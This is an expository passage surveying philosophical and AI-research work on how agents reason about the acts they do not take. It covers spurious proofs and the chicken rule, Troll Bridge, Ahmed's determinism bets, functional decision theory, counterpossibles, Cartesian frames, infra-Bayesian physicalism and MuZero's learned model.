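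Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, showed how to do without a halting oracle, which no computer has, if we know that the honest proofs take at most L steps. A spurious proof of that length could be combined with an honest one to prove, in slightly more than 2L steps, that the agent does not take the act. So the agent first searches all proofs up to this combined length, and if one proves that it will or won't take an act, it does the opposite. If the system is sound, the agent will then find no spurious proof before it finishes comparing the acts. A commenter objected that lengthening the preliminary search changes the agent, which might make the honest proofs longer. Nesov accepted that this could happen, but it doesn't in Newcomb's problem, because the honest proofs there don't depend on how the agent works.

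Under this rule, the agent can still predict what follows from its choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, it must not be able to prove "I cooperate", but it can prove "if I cooperate, so does the other player". Nesov suggested that controlling an event might mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given an assumption about one's own act.

The rule also seems to involve an agent that does what it has proved it won't do. In a comment on *Decision theory*, an online version of the chapter in *Embedded Agency*, a reader objected that no program can contradict its own algorithm. Nesov answered that it can, "for a certain value of 'can'". A programmer can write any rule for turning predictions into actions, including one that always contradicts them, but the agent can't receive a *correct* prediction and contradict it. The programmer specifies a response to a situation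 that will never arise, just as a planner works out where "left" leads although the robot will go right.

Within its assumptions, this repair still stands. A sound agent with an oracle makes the best choice if its payoff depends only on what it does and the system can prove the true payoff of each act. Outside those assumptions, there are several difficulties:

- The agent deliberately limits its knowledge of itself. Benson-Tilsen also doubted whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.
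- The rule needs a prover that draws all the obvious conclusions. Scott Garrabrant noted that a haphazard one might fail to prove "I take 5" and yet prove "I take 5 and 1+1=2". The rule would then not apply, but the agent could use the longer statement in a spurious proof.
- The rule responds only to proofs. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* imagines an agent that always pictures a number immediately before choosing it, and never at any other time. Anyone who had its brain scans could show that it was about to take the $5. That is strong evidence about its choice, but not a proof in arithmetic.

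For an agent that reasons with probabilities, the obvious version of the rule is to immediately take any act that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, this rule might only raise the act's probability from 0 to an infinitesimal, a number above 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

### Avoiding the comparison

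The problem arises because the agent compares what it will do with what it won't do. Fallenstein observed in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, that some agents don't need to make this comparison. A "satisficer" takes any act that it can prove is good enough. If good enough means at least 7, it can prove this about the $10 and take it without considering the $5. The theorem it relies on is about an act it does take, so the premise is true and the theorem can't be vacuously true.

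This repair requires somebody to choose the threshold. With a threshold of 4, the agent may take the $5, and with a threshold of 12 it can't justify taking either bill. A more useful agent would start with a fallback act and switch to another if it could prove that the other was better. Fallenstein called this a "meliorizer" and showed that it has the same problem. Suppose the fallback is to take the $10. The agent may prove that taking the $5 yields 5 and that taking the $10 yields 1, and so take the $5. The theorem about the $10 is then vacuously true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.

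### Two formal attempts

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) put the problem in a wider setting in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, which compares a graph-based method with a proof-based one.

The graph method is the surgery Salamon described, performed on the output of the agent's algorithm. Spurious proofs don't arise, because surgery removes whatever would have determined the output. But Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for drawing the graph. Such a method would have to recognize the same algorithm when it is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also have to handle an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. It is also unclear how far a change in the agent's output should affect programs that are related to the agent's without containing it, such as those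 that use a rough model of it.

The proof method, like Slepnev's agent, needs no graph. The program goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each act to see whether the system can prove that the act leads to that outcome, and it returns the first act that passes. An agent that uses this program to make its own choice gets the best outcome it can prove is attainable, for the reason Benson-Tilsen gave.

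The method fails when the program evaluates another agent's options. Suppose a machine can output High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and its only instruction is to output Low. The program must find the best output. If it checks Med before High, it finds a proof that Med yields 3, because the machine provably doesn't output Med, and so it recommends Med. The chicken rule can't help, because the program doesn't control what the machine does. Slepnev had predicted this kind of failure for his agent when it reasoned about others. The proof method therefore can't establish what another deterministic agent could have achieved, which is what someone who says "she could have done otherwise" usually wants to know.

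### Uncertainty and exploration

Any real machine may malfunction, so an agent should never be certain of what it will do. This uncertainty removes the division by zero, but it doesn't make the agent's expectations sensible, because the agent may now ask what would most likely have caused the unusual act. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and would take the better one only if cosmic rays struck its circuits. When it supposes that it takes the better act, it concludes that it is damaged and should pay a large sum to be reset, so it may rate the better act as the worse one. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%.

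A stronger measure is to make the agent try each act occasionally. If it takes the $10 a small fraction of the time, it will see that the $10 is worth 10. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent mustn't know in advance when it will experiment, or it might treat the results as irrelevant to its normal choices. One way to ensure this is to have the agent switch to another act whenever it becomes too confident about what it will do. This is the chicken rule, triggered by high confidence instead of proof. It suits logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute more. Such an algorithm can estimate its own program's output before computing it.

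An agent that experiments with every act will eventually try switching itself off, which it can't undo. In the discussion of *Decision theory*, a commenter called Gurkenglas proposed giving every act an infinitesimal probability *e* that never has any effect in practice. Suppose the agent accepts the spurious statement that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 0. It then takes the $5 with probability 1 − *e* and expects 5 − 5*e*. But the true average is 5 + 5*e*, so the statement doesn't make itself true, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails.

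Garrabrant replied with an example in which twins run the same program. Each takes either the $5 or the $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes the $10. If it reasons that its twin will match it, it expects 5 + 5*p*. If it can prove that its twin takes the $5, it expects 5 − 5*p*. If the agent takes the $5 whenever it finds two conflicting formulas for its expected payoff, then a proof that both twins take the $5 would make them take it, and Löb's theorem applies again. Gurkenglas answered that the random element prevents either twin from proving what the other does. Garrabrant thought this depended on promising the agent that its random bits affect nothing else in the world. With that promise, trying an action at random is much like intervening on it, so the programmer has already separated the agent from its surroundings.

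An experiment may also give the wrong answer when other people react to the agent. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. A single random theft might benefit her, since the interviewer can't foresee it and may not think a one-off worth punishing. But a policy of stealing would keep her from getting the job. If she learned about theft only from random thefts, she would overestimate its benefit.

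### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem (2019) shows that the chicken rule can fail even when the agent considers only its own acts. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. Staying has a utility of 0. Crossing has a utility of 10, or −10 if a troll blows up the bridge. The troll blows it up if the agent's formal system is inconsistent. In this example, the system is consistent, so crossing is safe.

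Suppose the agent has an oracle and plays chicken, checking first for a proof that it does not cross. It can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the system proves that crossing yields −10. It also proves that staying yields 0, so the comparison favors staying.
2. If the agent crosses all the same, it must be because of the chicken rule. So the system has proved that the agent does not cross.
3. But then the system can also prove that the rule makes the agent cross. So the system is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
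4. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, this is provable.

The agent stays where it is and gets 0. The guarantee for the chicken rule required the system to be able to prove the true payoff of each act. To prove that crossing yields 10, the system would have to prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent system of this kind can't do that.

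Crossing wouldn't *make* the system inconsistent, although a machine that crosses after proving that crossing is disastrous probably does have something wrong with it. The agent treats its act as evidence of a fault, as the agent with the cosmic rays does, and then avoids the act as though it would cause the fault. If it instead intervened on the act, and gave consistency the same high probability whether or not it crossed, it would cross.

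Exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. Every crossing the agent has seen will then have ended badly, so it will never cross for ordinary reasons and find out that doing so is safe.

### A different logic, or learning from promises

Another approach is to block Löb's theorem. Its proof assumes, among other things, that whatever is provable is provably provable. Common formal models of knowledge and belief make similar assumptions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these models become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and presents two logics that avoid this. An agent using such a logic might be unable to complete the argument for taking the $5. But provability in ordinary arithmetic does satisfy the assumptions, so this approach doesn't help an agent that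 acts on ordinary proofs. And if the agent learned in some other way that it would not take the $10, "taking 10 yields 0" would still be vacuously true.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) drops the requirement that the agent prove anything about acts it will not take. The agent faces a long series of decisions, and hypotheses recommend acts and predict their rewards. It has to keep testing the hypotheses that predict more than it expects to get, and it follows those whose predictions hold up. If the choice between the bills comes up repeatedly, some hypothesis will recommend the $10 and predict a reward of 10. The agent tests it, gets 10, and goes on taking the $10. No theorem can prevent this, because what counts against a hypothesis is a reward lower than it predicted.

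This repair is sound for the repeated problem, but it gives no guarantee about a choice that comes up only once. The agent learns that the $10 is worth 10 from the times it took the $10. When it takes the $5, it guesses from those times what the $10 would have paid, and the guess is bad if, as with the troll, the result depends on why the agent acts.

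## What to hold fixed when supposing a different act, from 2013

If the past and the laws of nature together fix what a person does, then in any history where she does something else, either the past or the laws are different. For most decisions, such as a judge's decision whether to raise his hand, the agent has no reason to care whether the difference is in the past or in the laws, as with Lewis's small miracle, a slight violation of the actual laws. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets that give an agent a reason to care, because their payoffs depend on what the past or the laws are like.

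### Two bets

In Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Alice is certain that determinism is true and must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Two of these four results can't happen. If Alice takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. It seems obvious that she should take Bet 2.

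Causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. P concerns the past, which Alice can't affect, so the theory gives P the same probability *p* whichever bet she considers:

- Bet 1 is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1.
- Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10.

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever *p* is, so Alice takes it and loses a dollar. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed concludes that a theory with this result "stands refuted".

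The reasoning is the same as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But Newcomb's predictor sometimes makes mistakes, so a person who takes both boxes might still find the million. In Alice's case, there is no lawful history in which she takes Bet 1 and P is true.

Ahmed's other case, from 2013, concerns the laws. Alice is almost certain that L, a statement of some deterministic laws, is true. She can bet on L, which pays $1 if L is true, or against L, which pays $1 if L is false. Suppose that L is true and she wins by betting on it. On Lewis's account, if she had bet against L, a small miracle would have made L false, and she would have won that bet too. McNamara (2024) shows in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that betting against L therefore has at least as high an expected value as betting on it. So causal decision theory permits Alice to bet against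 something she is almost certain of.

Schwarz describes the underlying problem in *Decision-making under determinism*. Alice has no causal control over the past or the laws, so it seems she should hold both fixed when she compares her options. But together they determine what she will do, so she can't hold both fixed and suppose that she acts differently.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor makes a similar point by imagining a demon that destroys the universe if it detects a violation of physics. In a world that obeys its laws, the demon never acts, so it shouldn't affect anyone's decisions. But if an agent supposes a small miracle whenever she supposes an act she won't take, she has to count the end of the universe among that act's results.

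### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

Some philosophers answer that Alice does not face a real decision, because nobody in her position can see herself as free. Others accept Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, call these philosophers "die-hard causalists" and ask how taking the bet differs from wishful thinking, since it can pay off only if the laws are broken.

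A more conciliatory reply holds the laws fixed instead of the past. Cian Dorr holds that if someone had acted differently, the laws would have been the same, and the past would have differed in microscopic ways that nobody would notice. On this view, if Alice took Bet 1, the past would have caused her to take it, and P would be false. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* explains that causal decision theory then gives the same verdicts as Ahmed on both bets. It still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because whether a box contains a million dollars is not a microscopic difference. But McNamara lists several authors who discuss deterministic counterexamples to this version too.

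Sandgren and Williamson prefer to keep the usual counterfactuals but ignore some of them. In their example, Simone is 99% sure of H, a proposition about the past. If she bets on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't bet. Causal decision theory values the bet at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90, although betting can only lose her $10. It may be true that she would win a car if H were true and she bet. They think she should disregard this, since she knows that she could bet while H is true only if the laws were different.

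Their "Selective Causal Decision Theory" has three steps:

1. Discard every combination of an act and a state of the world that the agent knows would violate the laws.
2. For each act, adjust the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate expected values as usual.

For Simone, betting is now worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. For Alice, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. An ordinary believer in determinism knows that some of the outcomes she considers would violate the laws, but she doesn't know which, so she discards none of them.

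Sandgren and Williamson want their theory to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it always does. If the agent knows that the predictor deduces her choice from the past and the laws, then taking both boxes and finding the million would violate the laws, so she has to discard that outcome. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box when the prediction is a deduction and both when it is 99.9% reliable, even though her choice has no effect on the contents in either case.

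McNamara's own reply appeals to how counterfactuals depend on context. Fred stands at the edge of a roof with no net below him, then steps back. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another answers that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Neither seems to be wrong, because they hold different facts fixed. McNamara develops a causal decision theory that takes more account of context and gives the answers Ahmed wants. Taking account of context is delicate, because an agent in Newcomb's problem who could reason like the second onlooker ("I would take one box only if the predictor had foreseen it") would take one box, which causal decision theorists reject.

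In *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022), Adam Elga considers theories that evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it, and argues that none can recommend both betting sensibly on the laws and taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024), Fusco replies that Elga assumes the agent starts with the same probabilities in both problems and changes them only by supposing acts. In causal decision theory, the best act can also depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each one, and that opinion may change as she deliberates. Such a change won't lead Alice to reject Bet 1, however, because that bet was $9 better for every value of *p*.

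### The agent's motives

Schwarz noticed a similar problem about the agent's own mind. In *Why would you do that?*, a person who is afraid of heights decides to stay away from a cliff edge. If supposing that she went to the edge means supposing that she was unafraid, then going may look better than staying away, because she would rather not have the fear. But going to the edge wouldn't cure her. If we hold her fear fixed, we have to suppose that a glitch in her brain made her walk to the edge and that she would probably turn around at once and see a doctor, which isn't what we wanted to imagine either.

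A commenter suggested that we normally presuppose certain things when we imagine another act. For example, we might presuppose that the agent's beliefs and desires stay the same and that she keeps acting on whatever reason she had for going until she arrives. Schwarz wondered how she would answer if asked why she was going, since she has strong reasons not to.

For a program, the corresponding choice is between changing its code and changing what the same code returns.

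### Supposing a different output

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, takes the second course. It treats an agent as carrying out a mathematical function that takes a description of a decision and returns an act. The agent should ask what would happen if this function returned each act. In Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the two theories differ only in what the agent supposes. Write P(*s* ‖ X) for the probability of a state *s* on the supposition X, and V(*a*, *s*) for the value of doing *a* in *s*. The value of an act *a* is then:

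- in causal decision theory, the sum over all *s* of P(*s* ‖ I do *a*) × V(*a*, *s*);
- in functional decision theory, the sum over all *s* of P(*s* ‖ my decision function returns *a*) × V(*a*, *s*).

As in timeless decision theory, predictions that depend on the function can change along with its output. In one example, Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death uses a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. The man can stay and have a peaceful evening or flee to Aleppo and arrive exhausted. Causal decision theory gives him no stable advice, because the more confident he is that he will stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. On functional decision theory, the book would have listed Aleppo if his function returned "flee", so fleeing would not save him, and he should stay and enjoy his evening.

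The theory does not treat every correlation this way. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion that some people are born with causes both smoking and cancer. A person's decision function doesn't affect whether she was born with the lesion, so if she likes smoking, she may as well smoke.

Schwarz, who reviewed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, calls some of the theory's other recommendations "insane". In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under the theory, this person should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they can predict a refusal. Schwarz answers that the person is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not one of his options.

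In another of his cases, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant having no children, the man might never have existed, and he is glad to exist. Under the theory, he should therefore have children, even though he exists whatever he now decides.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow their theory do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success. A person already facing the blackmailer does better by paying, but a person may never be blackmailed if blackmailers expect her to refuse. He adds that if we want to build agents that cooperate with their copies, we can give them different desires. For example, an agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will stay silent for ordinary reasons.

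For Alice, the theory seems to give the right answer. If her function returned "Bet 2", the past would have been one that causes her to take Bet 2, so she wins $1. But this depends on how we describe P. Suppose P is instead the proposition that the world was once in a particular physical state H, which in fact leads by the laws to her taking Bet 2. When Alice supposes that her function returns "Bet 1", she might also suppose that the past state was different, in which case P is false and she loses $1. Or she might keep H and the laws fixed and change only the mathematics, in which case P is still true and she wins $10. To choose between these answers, we need an account of what else would be different if a mathematical function had a different value.

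### If the impossible were so

Such a supposition is a counterpossible. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's standard theory of counterfactuals counts every counterpossible as true, because no possible world makes the "if" clause true and the rest false. On this theory, it is true that an agent would find a million dollars if her function returned "both boxes", and also true that she would find nothing if it did, so she can't use such statements to compare acts.

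Timothy Williamson (not Sandgren's co-author) defends the standard theory in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. He first argues that the truth of a counterfactual should depend only on whether its second clause is true in worlds where its first clause is true. For a counterpossible there are no such worlds, so nothing distinguishes one counterpossible from another, and either all of them are true or none are. Since "if A were so, A would be so" is always true, all of them are true.

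His second argument comes from mathematical proofs. To show that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician can suppose that *p* is the largest prime, multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to *p*, and add 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime up to *p*, so it must be prime. But it is larger than *p*, so it can't be prime. The mathematician would accept both "if *p* were the largest prime, this number would be prime" and "if *p* were the largest prime, this number would not be prime". An account that makes either statement false would invalidate the proof.

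Other counterpossibles seem false. Thomas Hobbes tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which is impossible. It seems false that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. Williamson thinks this impression is a mistake that comes from how we normally assess conditionals. We suppose the first clause, judge the second under that supposition, and give the whole conditional the same verdict. This works for ordinary suppositions, but it can't always be right. In the proof about primes, we reject a contradiction under the supposition, yet we accept the conditional that has that contradiction as its second clause.

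Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that mathematicians themselves rely on false counterpossibles. No algorithm can decide, for every sentence of elementary logic, whether it is valid. Nor can any algorithm decide whether every given program will eventually stop, or whether every given sentence of arithmetic is true. Computability theorists compare the difficulty of such problems by asking which would be solvable if others were:

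- If an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could decide which programs stop. This is true.
- If an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could decide arithmetical truth. This is false.

Both "if" clauses are impossible, so the standard theory makes both statements true. Every undecidable problem would then be reducible to every other, and the comparison would be pointless.

A defender can say that the mathematics is really about oracle machines, which are imaginary computers given all the answers to one problem. We can prove that a machine with the answers about validity can work out which programs stop, but can't work out arithmetical truth. Jenny replies that textbooks present the definition in terms of oracle machines as a precise version of a notion that readers already understand through the counterfactuals. The textbooks' approach is good evidence that mathematicians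 find the counterfactuals useful, though a student could perhaps learn the subject from the machines alone.

Jenny also rejects replacing the impossible algorithm with a possible machine. A "Zeus machine" would do its first step in a minute, its second in half a minute, and so on, finishing infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could decide validity without breaking any law of logic. But it could also decide both problems in some pairs where neither is reducible to the other, so questions about Zeus machines have different answers from the questions computability theorists ask.

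Jenny gives his counterfactuals a meaning by building substitutes for possible worlds from a known classification of problems by difficulty. In each substitute world, certain problems count as decidable. To assess a counterfactual that supposes validity is decidable, we look at the worlds where it is decidable and as little else as possible has changed. Arithmetical truth remains undecidable in those worlds. A plain contradiction holds in no world, so all conditionals that begin with one are true, as Williamson wants.

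Functional decision theory could use something similar, but it lacks the classification. Mathematicians have proved which problems become solvable given the answers to others, but nobody has a comparable theory of which facts would change if an agent's decision function had a different value. Williamson's arguments are less of an obstacle because they concern what English conditionals mean. A decision theorist could accept them and define another way of supposing an output, provided it gave definite probabilities.

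Schwarz doubts that this would be easy. If an agent supposes that her function returns something it doesn't, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic. But arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so her probabilities become inconsistent. It is also unclear how much else changes under the supposition. If supposing a different output here could also change what the function returns in another decision, an agent might choose an act for the benefits of doing something else on that other occasion.

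### "My function" and "this function"

Kocurek, who accepts causal decision theory, thinks functional decision theory often doesn't need counterpossibles. Suppose there are seven robots in a hall. "If seven were even" is an impossible supposition, but "if the number of robots in the hall were even" isn't, because there could have been eight. Likewise, "the function I use returns 'one box'" might be true because the agent used a different function. Kocurek thinks this reading gives the results Yudkowsky and Soares want in Newcomb's problem, Damascus and the smoker case. It also works for people, who don't know which function describes their decisions. Schwarz had similarly suggested supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A."

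This reading may not give them everything they want, though. In the prisoner's dilemma against an isolated machine that runs the agent's own algorithm, there is no obvious reason why the machine would have used a different function if the agent had. On the contingent reading, she should therefore defect. To expect the machine to match her, she has to suppose that the function they both use has a different value.

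Kocurek accepts that an artificial agent might know its source code and be certain that it would use the same function whatever that function returned. Such an agent would need counterpossibles, which he suggests understanding as changes in what words mean. To consider what would follow if whales were fish, for example, we might use "fish" in a sense that covers whales. Similarly, when an agent supposes a contradiction, a theorist can describe her as using "and" or "not" in an unusual sense, while the theorist's own probabilities remain consistent. This answers Schwarz's worry about consistency. Kocurek admits that words can be reinterpreted in far too many ways and that only the context shows which are reasonable. An agent making a decision would still need to know which reinterpretation to use.

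### Leong's circle

Chris Leong, who wrote *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, came to think that we can justify a way of evaluating counterfactuals only by using counterfactuals. He offered a prize for essays about this circularity.

Suppose Alice takes Bet 1 and loses a dollar. To show that this was a mistake, Ahmed has to say that she would have won a dollar with Bet 2. But a causal decision theorist who holds the past fixed will say that P would still have been false, so she would have lost $10. Both sides agree on everything that actually happened. Even if a thousand other people took Bet 2 and won, we can't apply their results to Alice without deciding what would have been different if she had taken Bet 2 too.

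One of several ways Taylor proposed to make sense of an agent's alternatives is to let the agent's beliefs about its own source code depend on the policy it is considering. If it supposes a different act, it also supposes that it has different code, so it never has to imagine the same code returning something else. This is much like Kocurek's contingent reading. Leong liked the idea but thought that anyone who tried to justify it would end up asking what counterfactuals are and why we want them, which leads back to the circularity problem.

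In another account, Taylor starts from agency and treats physics as something agents discover. Suppose one theory implies that all swans are white and another implies that there are black swans on a certain lake. To test them, someone has to choose to look at the lake. Taylor argued that two theories really disagree only if they predict different results in some situation, though that situation may never arise. So science presupposes agents who can choose between experiments.

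Leong answered that science needs counterfactuals but not agency. A scientist has to be able to say "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false," but she does not have to add that she *could* have run it. Taylor thought the two statements were practically equivalent, but a determinist may accept the first and deny that any other experiment was open to the scientist. Moore tried to close this same gap between "would" and "could."

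Leong's circle is different from the one Knecht found in Yudkowsky's essay. Knecht objected to a definition, and the fizzbin procedure answered that objection. Leong's circle concerns justification, so a procedure can't remove it. A program can do surgery on a causal graph, but we can still ask why anyone should use that graph and that kind of surgery.

Whether the circle is vicious depends on what we expect from a justification. We can't convince someone who accepts no counterfactuals. But we also can't argue for logic without making inferences, and few people give up logic for that reason. We can start from counterfactuals that everyone accepts, such as "if you dropped the glass, it would break", and use them to test a more general method.

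A method can also fail by its own standard. Suppose a causal decision theorist is programming a robot that will face Newcomb's problem next week, and the predictor hasn't examined it yet. The program will affect the prediction, so by her own counterfactuals she should build a robot that takes one box, which means a robot that doesn't follow her theory. This is a real criticism that uses only counterfactuals she accepts, but it doesn't prove that taking both boxes is irrational. Passing such a test proves less than failing it, because a bad method might also recommend itself.

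### Taking the options as given

Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2020, take an agent's options as given. A frame consists of a set W of worlds, a set A of options for the agent, a set E of ways the environment might be, and a function that assigns a world *a*·*e* to every combination of an option *a* and an environment *e*.

An agent can *ensure* something if some option brings it about in every environment in E. This definition handles Kenny's pack of cards. Let the options be the positions in the pack and the environments be the orders the cards might be in. Each position holds a red card in some orders and a black card in others, so the person can't ensure a red card and can't ensure a black one. But every position holds a card that is red or black in every order, so he can ensure that he gets a card that is red or black.

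The agent can *prevent* something if some option keeps it from happening in every environment. It can *observe* whether something is so if, for any two options *a* and *b*, it has a third option that amounts to "do *a* if it is so, and *b* if it isn't". Garrabrant's definitions imply that an agent can't observe something it can both ensure and prevent:

1. Suppose *a* ensures that the light is on, *b* prevents it, and the agent can observe whether the light is on.
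2. Then it has an option *c*: do *b* if the light is on, and *a* if it is off.
3. If the light is on under *c*, the result is the same as under *b*, so the light is off.
4. If the light is off under *c*, the result is the same as under *a*, so the light is on.

Both cases are contradictory, so no such option can exist. The agent that plays chicken with the universe is safe for a similar reason, since nobody can give it a correct proof of what it will do.

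Frames also show what an agent is holding fixed. In Newcomb's problem, if E settles what is in the large box, taking both boxes is better in every environment. If E settles only how the predictor works, the contents can vary with the act, and taking one box is better. For Alice, suppose W contains only histories that obey the laws. Then E can't settle whether P is true, because Bet 1 would have to combine with an environment in which P holds, and no lawful history contains both. P must vary with her choice, so she takes Bet 2. But someone who adds histories that break the laws to W can put P back into E and recommend Bet 1.

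The definition of a frame therefore doesn't determine which frame is correct. McCarthy and Hayes's two Martians, who divided the people at a meeting in different ways, would be using two frames for the same set of worlds.

### Looking for the running program

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, starts without a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains what goes wrong when an agent's theories predict only its own observations. If someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, every pixel goes black. The agent might take seriously the theory that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, because that is a very simple event in its experience. A physicist would find the theory absurd, since nothing in physics makes that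 camera special.

Kosoy and Appel's agent uses theories that describe the universe from the outside. It knows its own source code and looks for places in the universe where that code is running. If it finds the code running on certain inputs, it should expect to observe those inputs.

To do this, the agent needs a test for whether the universe is running a given program. A theory in their framework covers both mathematics and physics, relating the possible outputs of programs to the possible states of the universe. Roughly, a program is running if the state of the universe depends on its output. Suppose that, according to some theory, a lamp is lit with probability 90% if a program returns 1 and 20% if it returns 0. The two cases share a 20% chance of a lit lamp and a 10% chance of an unlit one. In the remaining 70%, the lamp's state depends on the output, so the agent concludes that the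 program is running with a probability of at least 70%. This is a minimum because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal other ways in which it depends on the program's output.

The agent then evaluates each policy, a rule for responding to whatever it observes. It keeps only those combinations of mathematics and physics in which its code returns what the policy prescribes on every history of observations the code actually runs on. It ignores what the code would return on histories that never occur. Finally, it assumes the worst case among the remaining combinations and chooses the policy whose worst case is best.

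This works only if the agent does not assign definite probabilities to its own future acts. The method would fail under an ordinary probabilistic theory, because the agent could rule out most of its policies in advance, and nearly every program would count as running. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory solves this by using a set of probability distributions instead of one. The lack of a definite prediction protects this agent in the way that the lack of a short proof of what it would do protected Slepnev's.

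The theory implies that, for an agent of this kind, things can never be worse because the universe runs more programs. Destroying the universe is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and adding another world is never bad, however much suffering it contains. Human preferences are plainly not like that. Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory and has said that every solution she knows of requires accepting something strange.

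Kosoy and Appel's theory also relies on a list of options, since it begins with a fixed set of acts. It then needs a description of how the universe would look if the agent's code returned an act it doesn't return. The agent gets this description from its own theories of the universe, preferring those that are simple and fit what it has observed. But the code returns only one act on any one occasion, so the agent has to use what it has learned elsewhere to judge what the other acts would have led to.

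## How learning agents represent the acts they do not take

A programmer wrote the entry for "left" in the planning robot's transition function, so it didn't matter that the robot never went left. A learning agent has to work out from experience what each act leads to, and experience only covers acts that somebody took.

### A model learned from play

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a well-documented early example. Its predecessor AlphaZero had a simulator with the rules of chess, Go and shogi, which supplied the legal moves in every position and the position that each move led to. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a neural network that has three parts:

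- One turns the recent positions into a "hidden state", which is a list of numbers.
- Another takes a hidden state and a candidate move, and returns a reward and a new hidden state. This is MuZero's transition function.
- The last takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end.

The hidden state doesn't have to describe a board. It only has to lead to accurate predictions of rewards, moves and results.

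In training, MuZero starts from a position in a recorded game and applies its transition function to the next five moves of that game. It then adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to what happened and to the results of its search. If no recorded game includes a certain move from that position, training on the position doesn't correct the network's prediction of what would follow the move, so that prediction has to come from similar positions where the move was played.

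In the current position, MuZero considers only the legal moves, which the environment supplies. Deeper in the search it has no such list, and its transition function returns a hidden state for any move, even an illegal one. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this works because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. The search prefers moves with a high predicted probability, so it rarely tries illegal ones.

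Deeper in the search, the agent's closest thing to a list of available moves is a prediction of which moves get played. A legal move may be rarely played only because it is usually bad. The network then gives it a low probability, as it does an illegal move, and the search may never examine it. This is a milder form of the problem with the robot whose program deletes "left" before comparing the acts. Random exploration during training reduces the problem, because some poor moves then get played.

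Using its learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games. In Go, it did as well as a program given the exact rules even when both had ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari video games, searching longer helped much less, and the benefit stopped growing at around 100 simulated sequences per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero also learned to play Ms. Pac-Man effectively with only six simulations per move in training, too few to try all eight possible acts each time.

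### An imitator that trusts its own guess

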